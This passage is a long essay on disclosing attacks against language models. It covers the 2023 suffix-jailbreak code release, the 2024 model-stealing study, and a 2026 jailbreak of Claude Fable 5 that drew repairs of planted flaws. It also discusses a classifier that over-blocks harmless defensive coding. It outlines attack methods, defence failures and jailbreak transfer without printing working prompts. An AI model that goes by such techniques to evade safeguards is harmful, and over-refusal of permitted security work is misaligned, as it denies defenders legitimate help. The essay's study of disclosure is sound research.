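In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues told the vendors about their attack, then published the program that carries it out, along with a paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The program automatically finds strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, make a model answer it. The team built the strings on open-weight models, but many also worked on commercial chatbots. The team released far more than Icaro Lab did two years later, when it withheld 20 poems that an attacker could replace fairly easily.

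Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the attack's success rates as 66% for Google's PaLM-2, 53.6% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

### What the team released and why

On their project page, Zou and colleagues say they thought it proper to disclose the research in full, including the code. The method was simple and resembled earlier published work, so they expected that "any dedicated team" would eventually discover it. People were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, so they thought releasing another attack would do little extra harm "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow once models began to act on their own, and wanted to make the danger clear before then.

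That argument about extra harm was good in 2023 but is weaker now that models work as agents that can read email and change files. A team releasing similar code today would have to make the case again.

The paper avoids quoting full prompts, and Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that the researchers had revealed some strings and kept others private to prevent widespread misuse. These precautions probably achieved very little, because anyone with the published code could make new strings. The newspaper also printed a complete string.

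### A few days' notice

The paper came out on Thursday, July 27. According to Metz, the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week, so the companies had a few days at most to prepare. None of the three announced a fix in its response. Anthropic said it was looking for ways to block such attacks and had more work to do. OpenAI said it appreciated the disclosure. Google said its chatbot, Bard, already had guardrails like those the research suggested, and it would keep improving them.

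Fast Company Middle East reported that the notice gave the companies time to block the exact attacks in the paper, though not the whole class. However, Willison, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reports that one of the published strings worked on ChatGPT when he tried it on the day of publication. He used a programming tool, not ChatGPT's website, where OpenAI may have been blocking the string.

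Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, two of the six people on the project page, were also on the team that gave OpenAI 90 days' notice of the training-data attack. That team sent OpenAI its draft about a month after the suffix paper appeared. Metz named only the other four people as the suffix paper's authors, so Carlini and Nasr may have had no say in when it was published.

A longer embargo would not have produced a complete fix, because nobody knew of one. "There is no obvious solution," said Zico Kolter, one of the researchers. But three months would have let the vendors build and test filters against this kind of string, and the team gave no reason in its release statement for hurrying.

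### What defenders can do with the code

Sending the program privately to the three companies would have left out the thousands of other organisations that run open-weight models, and no researcher could have contacted them all. Because the code is public, any of these organisations can test the attack on its own model. By November 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, listed 519 copies of the project made by other users and 3,836 users who had bookmarked it. The counts do not show how many of these people were defenders.

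Code is also more useful than a list of strings for training a safer model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks gave protection that soon failed. Only generating new attacks during training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack generated. A developer who wants to try this on a chatbot needs code that generates attacks.

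Public code also lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions. If two teams each write their own version of an attack, a difference in their results may come from the attacks rather than the defences. But a shared test can become too easy to pass. Nasr and colleagues complain that many researchers now take the 2023 program, or a fixed set of old jailbreaks, run it unchanged against a new defence and report success. The automated judges that score these tests can also be fooled, so Nasr's team checked its own successful attacks by hand.

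### Defences that failed when the attacker knew them

In computer security, a defence has to hold against an attacker who knows how it works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. AI researchers have had to relearn it several times. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner showed that defences for image classifiers could give what they called a false sense of security. Other teams have kept breaking published defences with variants of simple, known attacks.

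Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models in October 2025. They took 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests, and adapted their attacks to each one. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Andy Zou, who also co-wrote the suffix paper, was first author of the 2024 paper on Circuit Breakers, a defence that failed every time. PIGuard did best of four filters that screen text for attacks, but 71% of attacks still got past it.

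MELON, one of the 12 defences, gives a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from reading about a defence. It relies partly on a test that attackers aren't supposed to know about. The team's attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the test, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and code. So publishing MELON did help attackers, but the defence was already failing badly while its workings were secret. Google keeps the workings of its Model Armor filter private, and the team still got past it more than 90% of the time. However, the attack program had access to the filters' scores, which a real attacker often doesn't.

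Other teams have found much the same. In 2025 Zhan and others tested eight defences against prompt injection and got past all of them more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an AI attacker that learned from its failures, on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

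That success may not carry over to jailbreaks. A program can search an answer for a known password, but it can't reliably recognise instructions for making a weapon with the same kind of search.

These studies are the best evidence for openness, but they support publishing defences at least as much as attacks. Nasr and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defence to release its code and make it easy for people to attack by hand. Humans were the most successful attackers in their own study. More than 500 people entered a contest the team held, and together they succeeded on every test in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated attack. In their ethics statement, the researchers accept that criminals could misuse their methods but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous, because companies would keep relying on defences that only appear to work.

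### How the attack stands today

In 2023, Zou and colleagues suspected that automated attacks would prove faster and more effective than handwritten ones. This has mostly not happened for their own kind of attack. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included two of the same people, described such attacks as slow, expensive and still unreliable. The original program needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce one short string, and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

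Newer safeguards are only part of the explanation. The 2023 paper found that GPT-4 resisted the attack better than GPT-3.5 and that Claude 2 rarely failed, but cautioned against reading much into these results. The open-weight model attacked in the paper had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made ChatGPT unusually easy to attack. Claude's website also seemed to screen requests before they reached the model. Attacks of this kind can still work. In 2025, a related method beat one of the 12 defences 96% of the time.

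Automated attacks have since succeeded by another method, in which language models write ordinary-looking prompts. The AI attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* extracted every secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds, and took somewhat longer to do the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 2023 code therefore adds little to what an attacker can now do to a leading commercial model. It is probably more useful against a weakly protected open-weight model, which an attacker can query as often as the hardware allows.

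### What authors have to reconcile

A researcher with a new attack has to satisfy groups who want different things. Reviewers want to run the code before they believe the results. The vendor wants the researcher to wait until it has a fix, while people defending other systems want the code immediately. Anything the researcher publishes for these groups also helps readers who might misuse the attack.

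In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that efforts to limit harm and to warn vendors were not widespread. They compare the field to "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission but with good intentions. They left out papers that had not been peer-reviewed, and gave as an example the suffix paper, which went online without anyone having to approve its disclosure plan.

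Peer review creates another difficulty. Lent and colleagues repeat a thought experiment in which a company employee reviews an anonymous paper and finds that it reveals a severe flaw in the employer's software. Telling the employer could protect many users but would break the confidentiality reviewers owe authors. The reviewer would not face this choice if the authors had told the company before submitting. This situation must be fairly common in AI, because many reviewers work for the companies whose models the papers attack.

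### What three conferences require

Conferences can settle some of these conflicts, because academics need to publish in them. The table compares two leading security conferences, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), with NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The rules come from USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), IEEE S&P's call for papers, and NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026).

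| | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE S&P 2027 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Authors must release what they can and explain what they withhold | Strongly encouraged | Code encouraged; authors should give enough information to reproduce the results |
| Ethics statement | Strongly encouraged | Compulsory | Compulsory checklist, but no separate section |
| Notice to vendors | No requirement in the call | Compulsory by the deadline for answering reviewers, with rare exceptions | Authors should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure |

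IEEE S&P has the strictest rule about telling vendors. Authors who have not told them by the time they submit must explain why and describe their plan for doing so, and reviewers may count the lack of notice as a reason to reject the paper. But the conference sets no minimum time between notice and publication and lets authors post a paper online during the review, so the few days' notice that Zou and colleagues gave would have met the rule.

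NeurIPS lets the vendor set the terms. This works if the vendor has a reasonable procedure, but Piao and colleagues found that many have none. Anthropic sets itself no deadline for agreeing to publication, so an author who strictly followed the NeurIPS rule could wait indefinitely.

USENIX has the firmest rule on code, accepting papers only if authors publish everything they can. It allows authors to withhold material from the public because of "adversarial risk", but still wants reviewers to see that material in confidence if possible. The 2026 rules let authors withhold an attack program to stop people misusing it before defences were in place. The new wording has no such end point, which suits an attack that nobody knows how to fix but could also let authors withhold code permanently. USENIX made the ethics appendix optional at the same time, so reviewers may have less information when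 they judge a paper's ethics.

USENIX also lets authors postpone publication. A paper from the first round of submissions would normally appear soon after mid-January 2027, but its authors can ask to hold it until the conference opens on August 11. This gives a vendor almost seven extra months if the authors have told the vendor and have not posted the paper elsewhere.

At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a separate committee checks whether a paper's code works and awards badges to papers that pass. Researchers can delay the release of exploits under embargo, but the committee will not evaluate material that will never be public, so researchers who permanently withhold a dangerous program cannot earn a badge. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, makes its reproducibility statement optional, so authors there can withhold code more easily.

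### Would a dedicated team have found it anyway?

Zou and colleagues defend release largely on the grounds that a competent attacker would have found the method anyway. If so, publishing it does the public little harm and helps defenders a great deal.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* gives some reason to doubt that others would soon have found the attack. The researchers ask why nobody had built one like it before, since theirs made only small changes to known techniques. Most earlier attempts on chatbots had failed. They suggest that others had focused on easier targets, and that models worth attacking had only recently appeared. If so, somebody else would probably have succeeded fairly soon. But even a few months' delay has some value if vendors use it, and the researchers claimed only that a dedicated team would find the attack "ultimately".

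The usual reply is that most people who misuse chatbots are not dedicated teams. Shevlane and Dafoe described this gap in skill. Released code saves a skilled group a few weeks, but it gives somebody with modest programming skills an attack they would never have had. This does not establish whether criminals actually use such code.

The strings were more dangerous to release than the program, because running the program required suitable hardware and some technical knowledge, while anyone could paste a string into a chatbot. Zou and colleagues were right to be more careful with the strings, although one person who ran the program could post the resulting strings for everyone else.

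The reply is also weaker now than it was in 2023. Language models can now rebuild many attacks from the published paper, as Fang and colleagues showed, so withholding code delays a novice much less. Withholding the description too would be more effective, but then reviewers and defenders could not check the work.

Releasing the suffix code was probably right, because the models of 2023 could do only limited harm, no complete fix was coming, and researchers needed a common test. The short notice is harder to defend. The team could have given the program to the vendors and a few groups working on defences, waited 90 days, and then published the same paper and code.

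## Showing an attack on retired models: the model-stealing study of 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) showed that an outsider could copy one layer of a commercial language model by sending it queries. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, published full results for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which OpenAI had shut down two months earlier. They also measured two GPT-3.5 models that were still in use, but withheld those figures at OpenAI's request.

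### What the attack recovered

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, then multiplies the list by a large table of parameters, W, to get a score for every token it knows:

scores = W × (list of h numbers)

The number h is the model's width, and W is its final layer. A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a width of only a few thousand. Because the width is smaller, the model's lists of 100,000 scores all lie in a space of only h dimensions, just as points in a room might all lie on one flat sheet. Anyone who collects enough lists can count the dimensions and learn the width.

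The team could also recover W itself from the same lists, apart from an unknown transformation that the method cannot undo. After allowing for that transformation, their copy of ada's final layer had a typical error of 0.0005. In their tests on open models, using random numbers instead of a copy gave an error of about 0.02.

Vendors often keep a model's size secret, and the width is a good clue to it. The layer itself is less useful because it is a small part of the model and cannot run alone. The team saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. It was still surprising that the attack worked on a commercial product, because earlier methods for copying a model exactly had worked only on small networks.

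The table gives the results for the five OpenAI models in the study, with the shutdown dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | January 4, 2024 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | January 4, 2024 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | September 28, 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | September 28, 2026 |
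| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | September 28, 2026 |

The team did not copy the layer of the last three models, in order to keep their parameters secure.

### Whom the team told and what changed

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) began as an idea in 2020, according to the team's blog post of the same title. The researchers saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They built a trial version in November and notified vendors in December. Google changed its service after 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3.

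The team told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, because a variant of the attack might work there. Among commercial models, the team attacked only OpenAI's, because no other company had given permission in advance. OpenAI confirmed afterwards that the model widths they had found were right, and the team then deleted the data.

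Google and OpenAI restricted the use of two developer settings in the same request. One setting showed the probability the model assigned to each token, and the other let the customer adjust those probabilities. The attack cost about ten times less with both settings, so the restriction made it more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered the second setting, and its models were not vulnerable.

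The 90-day disclosure period suited this flaw better than the memorised text in ChatGPT, because the weakness lay partly in the interface, which a vendor can change for every customer at once without retraining the model.

Another team found the flaw before the embargo ended. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used nearly the same method on another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo between February 1 and 19, 2024. They measured the model's width as at most about 4,600 and guessed that it was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two. They published that guess in the same month as Carlini and colleagues' paper. Withholding OpenAI's figures therefore kept the exact, confirmed width private, but anyone could find a rough estimate. The rediscovery also supports Carlini and colleagues' argument for publishing, that malicious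 people would probably find such a simple attack anyway.

Finlayson and colleagues doubted that vendors should fix the vulnerability at all. A model's score lists work like a signature, so customers could use them to detect unannounced changes to the model. Outsiders have few other ways to check for such changes, and the fix made this method more expensive.

### Had OpenAI really retired the models?

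The dates support the team's account for ada and babbage. OpenAI announced in July 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that it would retire both models on January 4, 2024, and the paper appeared that March. The team says all five models were available on January 1, so it probably attacked ada and babbage while customers could still use them and published after the shutdown.

Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models, retired ada and babbage later than OpenAI did. According to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, customers with existing deployments could keep them until July 5, 2024, almost four months after the paper came out. New customers could not sign up, so few people can have been affected.

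A customer could have guessed the widths of these two models from Microsoft's documentation, though not the contents of the layer. *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* includes related products built on ada and babbage that turn text into lists of numbers. The lists are 1,024 numbers long for ada and 2,048 for babbage, the same widths that the team recovered.

The paper gives the width of babbage-002 on the grounds that disclosure could do no harm because OpenAI had deprecated ada, babbage and babbage-002. It was wrong about babbage-002, which was the replacement for the other two. OpenAI redirected requests for "ada" and "babbage" to it after January 4, 2024, and did not announce its retirement until September 2025. The mistake probably did little damage, since a width alone is of limited use and the team did not copy the layer.

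A "deprecated" model is easy to mistake for a retired one. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced the model's retirement, but customers can still use it until the shutdown date. A researcher who wants the safety of demonstrating an attack on a retired model has to check that the model has been shut down. Even then, OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange continued access on dedicated capacity.

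Both GPT-3.5 models were due to shut down in September 2026 and no longer appear on OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements. The reason for publishing ada's width would now apply to their widths too, but the paper gives no end date for OpenAI's request.

### Three practices that look alike

A paper that reports an attack on an old model may be doing any of three things, and they protect people to different degrees.

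Carlini and colleagues published figures only for ada and babbage, which had been withdrawn. Readers learn that the attack worked on a real commercial service, while anything specific to a live model stays private. But the paper explains the attack in full, and the attack also applied to Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. If the two companies had not changed their interfaces, a reader could have used it against a current model the day the paper came out.

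People keep using an old model, and building products on it, while it is still online. Ahmed and colleagues extracted book text from GPT-4.1 in August and September 2025, and OpenAI does not plan to shut that model down until January 14, 2027, more than a year after they published. The model's age did not protect its users, so they had to rely on the 90 days' notice. Researchers could sometimes protect users better by waiting until the shutdown to publish. OpenAI promises at least six months' warning before it shuts down its main models, so researchers can look up the date.

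**Testing an open-weight stand-in.** Researchers can test an attack on a model whose parameters are public instead of on a commercial one. They don't need a vendor's permission, and other people can repeat the test. The model-stealing team first tried their method on six open models whose widths they knew, and their estimates were within one of the true width on five. On the sixth, a small version of GPT-2, they measured 757 instead of 768 and found that the model used only 757 of its dimensions. They could not have checked that on a closed model. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so an attack that harms its users will continue to harm them.

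### GPT-2 as a less harmful target

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether large language models repeat passages from their training data. They chose GPT-2 "to minimize real-world harm", an early example of choosing a stand-in model for ethical reasons. OpenAI had released the model publicly and trained it on public web pages, so anything that leaked was already online.

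GPT-2 was also a good scientific choice because OpenAI had never released its exact training data, so the team could not accidentally build an attack that relied on knowing it. They picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and OpenAI helped to confirm that more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training data. The best version of the attack was correct for 67% of the passages it picked out.

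One passage contained a real person's name, address, email, and telephone and fax numbers, which had appeared online as contact details for a software project. The team redacted them in the paper, reasoning that repeating public information outside the setting where someone shared it can violate that person's privacy.

They also checked whether the result applied to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, without attacking it. OpenAI had published 1,000 samples of GPT-3's writing, and at least one contained a memorised passage. Within the GPT-2 family, larger models memorised more, which suggested that the problem would grow.

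### If the attack transfers, an old target protects little

The usual objection to demonstrating attacks on retired models is that an attack on one model can also work on another. A reader could try a jailbreak published for a retired model on the current one.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this under unusually controlled conditions. They started with 75 small models, trained on 25 collections of text with three random starting points for each. They made two safety-trained versions of every model, using the same examples in a different order, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models. For each pair of models, they then calculated the correlation between the prompts' success rates, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

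| What the two models shared | Average correlation | Success of the first model's best prompts on the second |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 99.4% of the original rate |
| The same training text, in separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model, which kept most of their effectiveness even on a model developed separately. If commercial models behave similarly, publishing a strong jailbreak for a retired model gives attackers a good starting point for attacking its successor, particularly if the vendor built both on the same base model.

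The best prompt was less stable across models. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of model pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate training runs on the same text. An attacker would therefore do better with a list of prompts from an old model than with only the best one, which is a reason for researchers to publish as few prompts as possible.

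These results probably overstate how well attacks carry over from a commercial model to its successor. All the models were small and had the same design, and in the main experiment they had the same safety training. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for six of the models, sharing a base model mattered about as much as before. But a commercial successor usually has stronger safety training than the model it replaces, and may have filters around it.

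Evidence from larger models is less systematic. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) shows one jailbreak written against a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that also worked on a model more than 500 times smaller. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally. If that is right, a vendor cannot assume that training a new model separately will protect it from an old attack.

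Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, discussed such attacks on a podcast on September 24, 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models "transferred straight to frontier systems". The podcast's summary gives no model names, dates or success rates. Fredrikson helped write the 2023 suffix paper, so the remark may describe that result rather than a new one. It supports the idea that people can use small open models to develop attacks on the best commercial ones, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

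### If the attack does not transfer, a vendor can call it out of date

The suffix attack also shows how quickly a result can become outdated. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* puts the attack's success rate at over 45% on the first Claude model, but it was only 2.1% on Claude 2. Someone who had tested only the older model would have badly overestimated the danger to people using the newer one.

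Even a recent paper may include results on older models. *GUARD* (August 2025), which generates role-play scenarios to jailbreak models, tested whether scenarios written for one model also worked on others, for example by trying GPT-3.5 scenarios on Vicuna, LongChat and Llama 2. Transferred scenarios succeeded about 75% of the time on the Llama-based models. But Llama 2 was two years old when the paper appeared, and a vendor could fairly reply that a result on Llama 2 is very weak evidence about its current product.

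Another problem with open-weight stand-ins is that they lack the safeguards that surround a model in a commercial service. Ahmed and colleagues knew from earlier work that Llama 3.1 70B could recite whole books, but they did not assume that commercial systems would. They used the earlier findings mainly to choose which books to try, then repeated the experiment on the commercial systems.

A vendor that calls a finding out of date can check this much more easily than the researcher can. It can run the old prompts on its current model in an afternoon and publish the success rate. It should run each prompt many times, because a single refusal could lead it to report in good faith that an attack had stopped working when it had not. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, nearly one in five prompts got both the lowest and the highest possible harmfulness scores within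 ten attempts on the same model.

### Why both objections cannot hold in full

Critics sometimes say that a demonstration on an old model is both dangerous and irrelevant. These complaints conflict when they concern the same exploit and the same current model. If the exploit works as well on the current model as on the old one, publishing it endangers current users, which makes the result relevant to them. If it never works on the current model, the vendor is right that the result is out of date, and publication gives attackers nothing to use against that model.

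Both complaints can be partly true. Suppose an exploit succeeded 60% of the time on a retired model and succeeds 15% of the time on its successor. The vendor can truthfully say it has stopped three-quarters of the attacks that used to succeed. But if the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

An old jailbreak may fail on the vendor's newer model but still work on a competitor's model, or on an open-weight model that somebody runs at home. A researcher who relies on the target's retirement therefore has to consider other models too. This is a good reason to warn several vendors, as the model-stealing team did.

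Demonstrating an attack on an old model works best when newer models share the weakness but the same exploit fails on them, because readers get a warning without a working tool. The 2020 GPT-2 study warned that larger models would memorise private text, and they did. But the standard method recovered almost nothing from ChatGPT, the most popular model, until researchers found a new prompt in 2023.

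The model-stealing attack worked as well on live models as it did on ada, so the protection came from changing the interfaces, not from withholding the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI could not call the result out of date, because it had confirmed that the attack gave the right widths for those models. Other researchers could copy this arrangement by testing the current model in private, asking the vendor to confirm the result and publishing details only for the old model. They would need a vendor willing to cooperate, and in this study only OpenAI gave permission.

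## When a jailbreak report reached the government: Claude Fable 5, 2026

In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after releasing them. The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found that Claude Fable 5 would help locate security flaws in software if they asked it for a repair instead of a security review. The earlier reports had caused vendors some embarrassment and repair work, but after this one every customer lost access to a product for 19 days.

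### From release to shutdown and back

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order would also have shut out Anthropic's own noncitizen employees.

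The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Two weeks later, on June 26, officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter.

### Who heard first

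Anthropic probably had Amazon's report before the government acted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, described the report on June 14 in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had privately shown her the report and asked for her opinion. She wrote that nobody had expected the order, which suggests that she read the report before the order came. Kahn writes that the administration heard about the flaw after Anthropic did, partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to the White House. On June 15, it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic or why Amazon had tested the model.

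CNAS's account is less favourable to Anthropic. It says the Commerce Department stepped in after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. If Amazon found the flaw after the public release, Anthropic had at most three days, which is very little time to fix a jailbreak but enough to switch a model off. Anthropic may have had longer, because Amazon's researchers also tested Mythos, which was available only to trusted partners. Amazon was one of them and could have started testing before June 9.

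The accounts also differ on the evidence. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, while Anthropic and Kahn mention only Amazon. CNAS also quotes Anthropic as saying that the claim rested on "verbal evidence", although Moussouris had read a written paper that Anthropic had supplied. The company may have meant that officials explained their reasons only verbally, or that they were relying on something other than the paper. In mid-June Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the public knew Amazon's work mainly through people with a stake in the dispute and a reviewer Anthropic had chosen.

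Amazon and Anthropic already had a private way to exchange such findings. Both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as part of that agreement. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, described the agreement to a congressional subcommittee on June 4, five days before Fable 5 came out. Even if Amazon used it, a private agreement between companies gives the finder no reason to keep a danger from the government and doesn't guarantee the vendor time to respond before the government hears.

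### A jailbreak or a request for repairs?

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so the repairs showed where the flaws were. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

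The administration called this a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". It had some reason for alarm. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated environments in which the UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability, as Kahn notes, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. The institute had also jailbroken Fable 5 before Amazon's report became public. According to CNAS, this took hours for single exchanges and days for longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Officials who heard of another failure in the model's first week could not have known immediately how extensive it was.

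Some people doubted that security was the whole reason for the order. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". In remarks that CyberScoop published, Senator Mark Warner asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part. One anonymous remark and an opposition senator's suspicion are weak evidence of motive. Still, a vendor who read these remarks would have found it hard to predict which reports might lead to another order.

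Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic names could produce the same demonstration, including its small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

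This is good evidence that Amazon's examples did not show any unusual ability, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have unlocked. Known flaws and deliberately planted ones are suitable for checking whether a safeguard works, because the tester knows the right answers. But they may be easy to find, and the known ones may have appeared in the models' training data. To learn whether the same request drew out Fable 5's full skill, somebody would have to try it on code with subtle flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in the report.

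Moussouris went further and denied that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard. Programmers ask for repairs and tests every day, and she called this work the most valuable thing a model can do for defensive security. She said the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model without it would be worse at defence. She also compared the order with the 2013 export controls on "intrusion software", which she had spent years helping to renegotiate. The broad wording of those controls accidentally covered the sharing of information about flaws.

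About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do the same work, a claim Anthropic's tests later supported. Most had not read Amazon's paper, so they were relying on their general view of such tools and could not judge the paper's specific finding.

Moussouris is right that the requests were ordinary, but an ordinary request can still help an attacker. Attackers have long studied patches to find the flaws they fix, which is one reason Anthropic gives for blocking automatic exploit creation. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, while Anthropic mentions a demonstration exploit. These may be the same thing, since a common way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. Nobody can tell from such a script whether its owner means to protect a system or break into one.

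The jailbreak was so simple that naming the class of attack almost gives away the exploit. But Fable 5 was offline when Moussouris and the press described the jailbreak in mid-June. The shutdown worked like a temporary retirement, because readers could not try the method on the model at the time, and Anthropic had a filter ready when the model came back.

### What the new filter blocks

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

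Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure, which makes the 99% hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and that the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and one malicious one, so even a low false alarm rate can mean that nearly all flagged requests are harmless.

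When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. So the block may do little to hinder an attacker on easy flaws like those in Amazon's report. It matters more for difficult flaws, where Fable 5's extra skill would help. A defender whose request is blocked by mistake also loses access to that skill.

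In July Anthropic published the categories it uses to decide what its classifiers should block. Repairing simple or already known flaws counts as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find counts as low risk. Much of what Amazon's researchers did seems to fall into these two groups. Anthropic blocks such work anyway as part of a "safety margin", probably harmless requests that it refuses so that it catches more of the harmful ones. Even before the order, Anthropic had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

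Moussouris saw the false alarms as proof that her warning was right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and will have to work with the weaker model whenever the filter misfires. She adds that other American vendors now feel pressure to block too much because they fear similar orders. She was wrong to think that Anthropic could not meaningfully block the technique, but she correctly predicted that the fix would hinder defenders. How much it hinders them depends on the false alarm rate, which Anthropic could publish without helping anyone attack the model.

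### How Anthropic would score a jailbreak

In June, the two sides spent much of their argument on how serious the jailbreak was, but they had no common way to measure that. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

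The person scoring a jailbreak rates it on four axes:

- Capability gain (G) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- Breadth (B) is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores zero.
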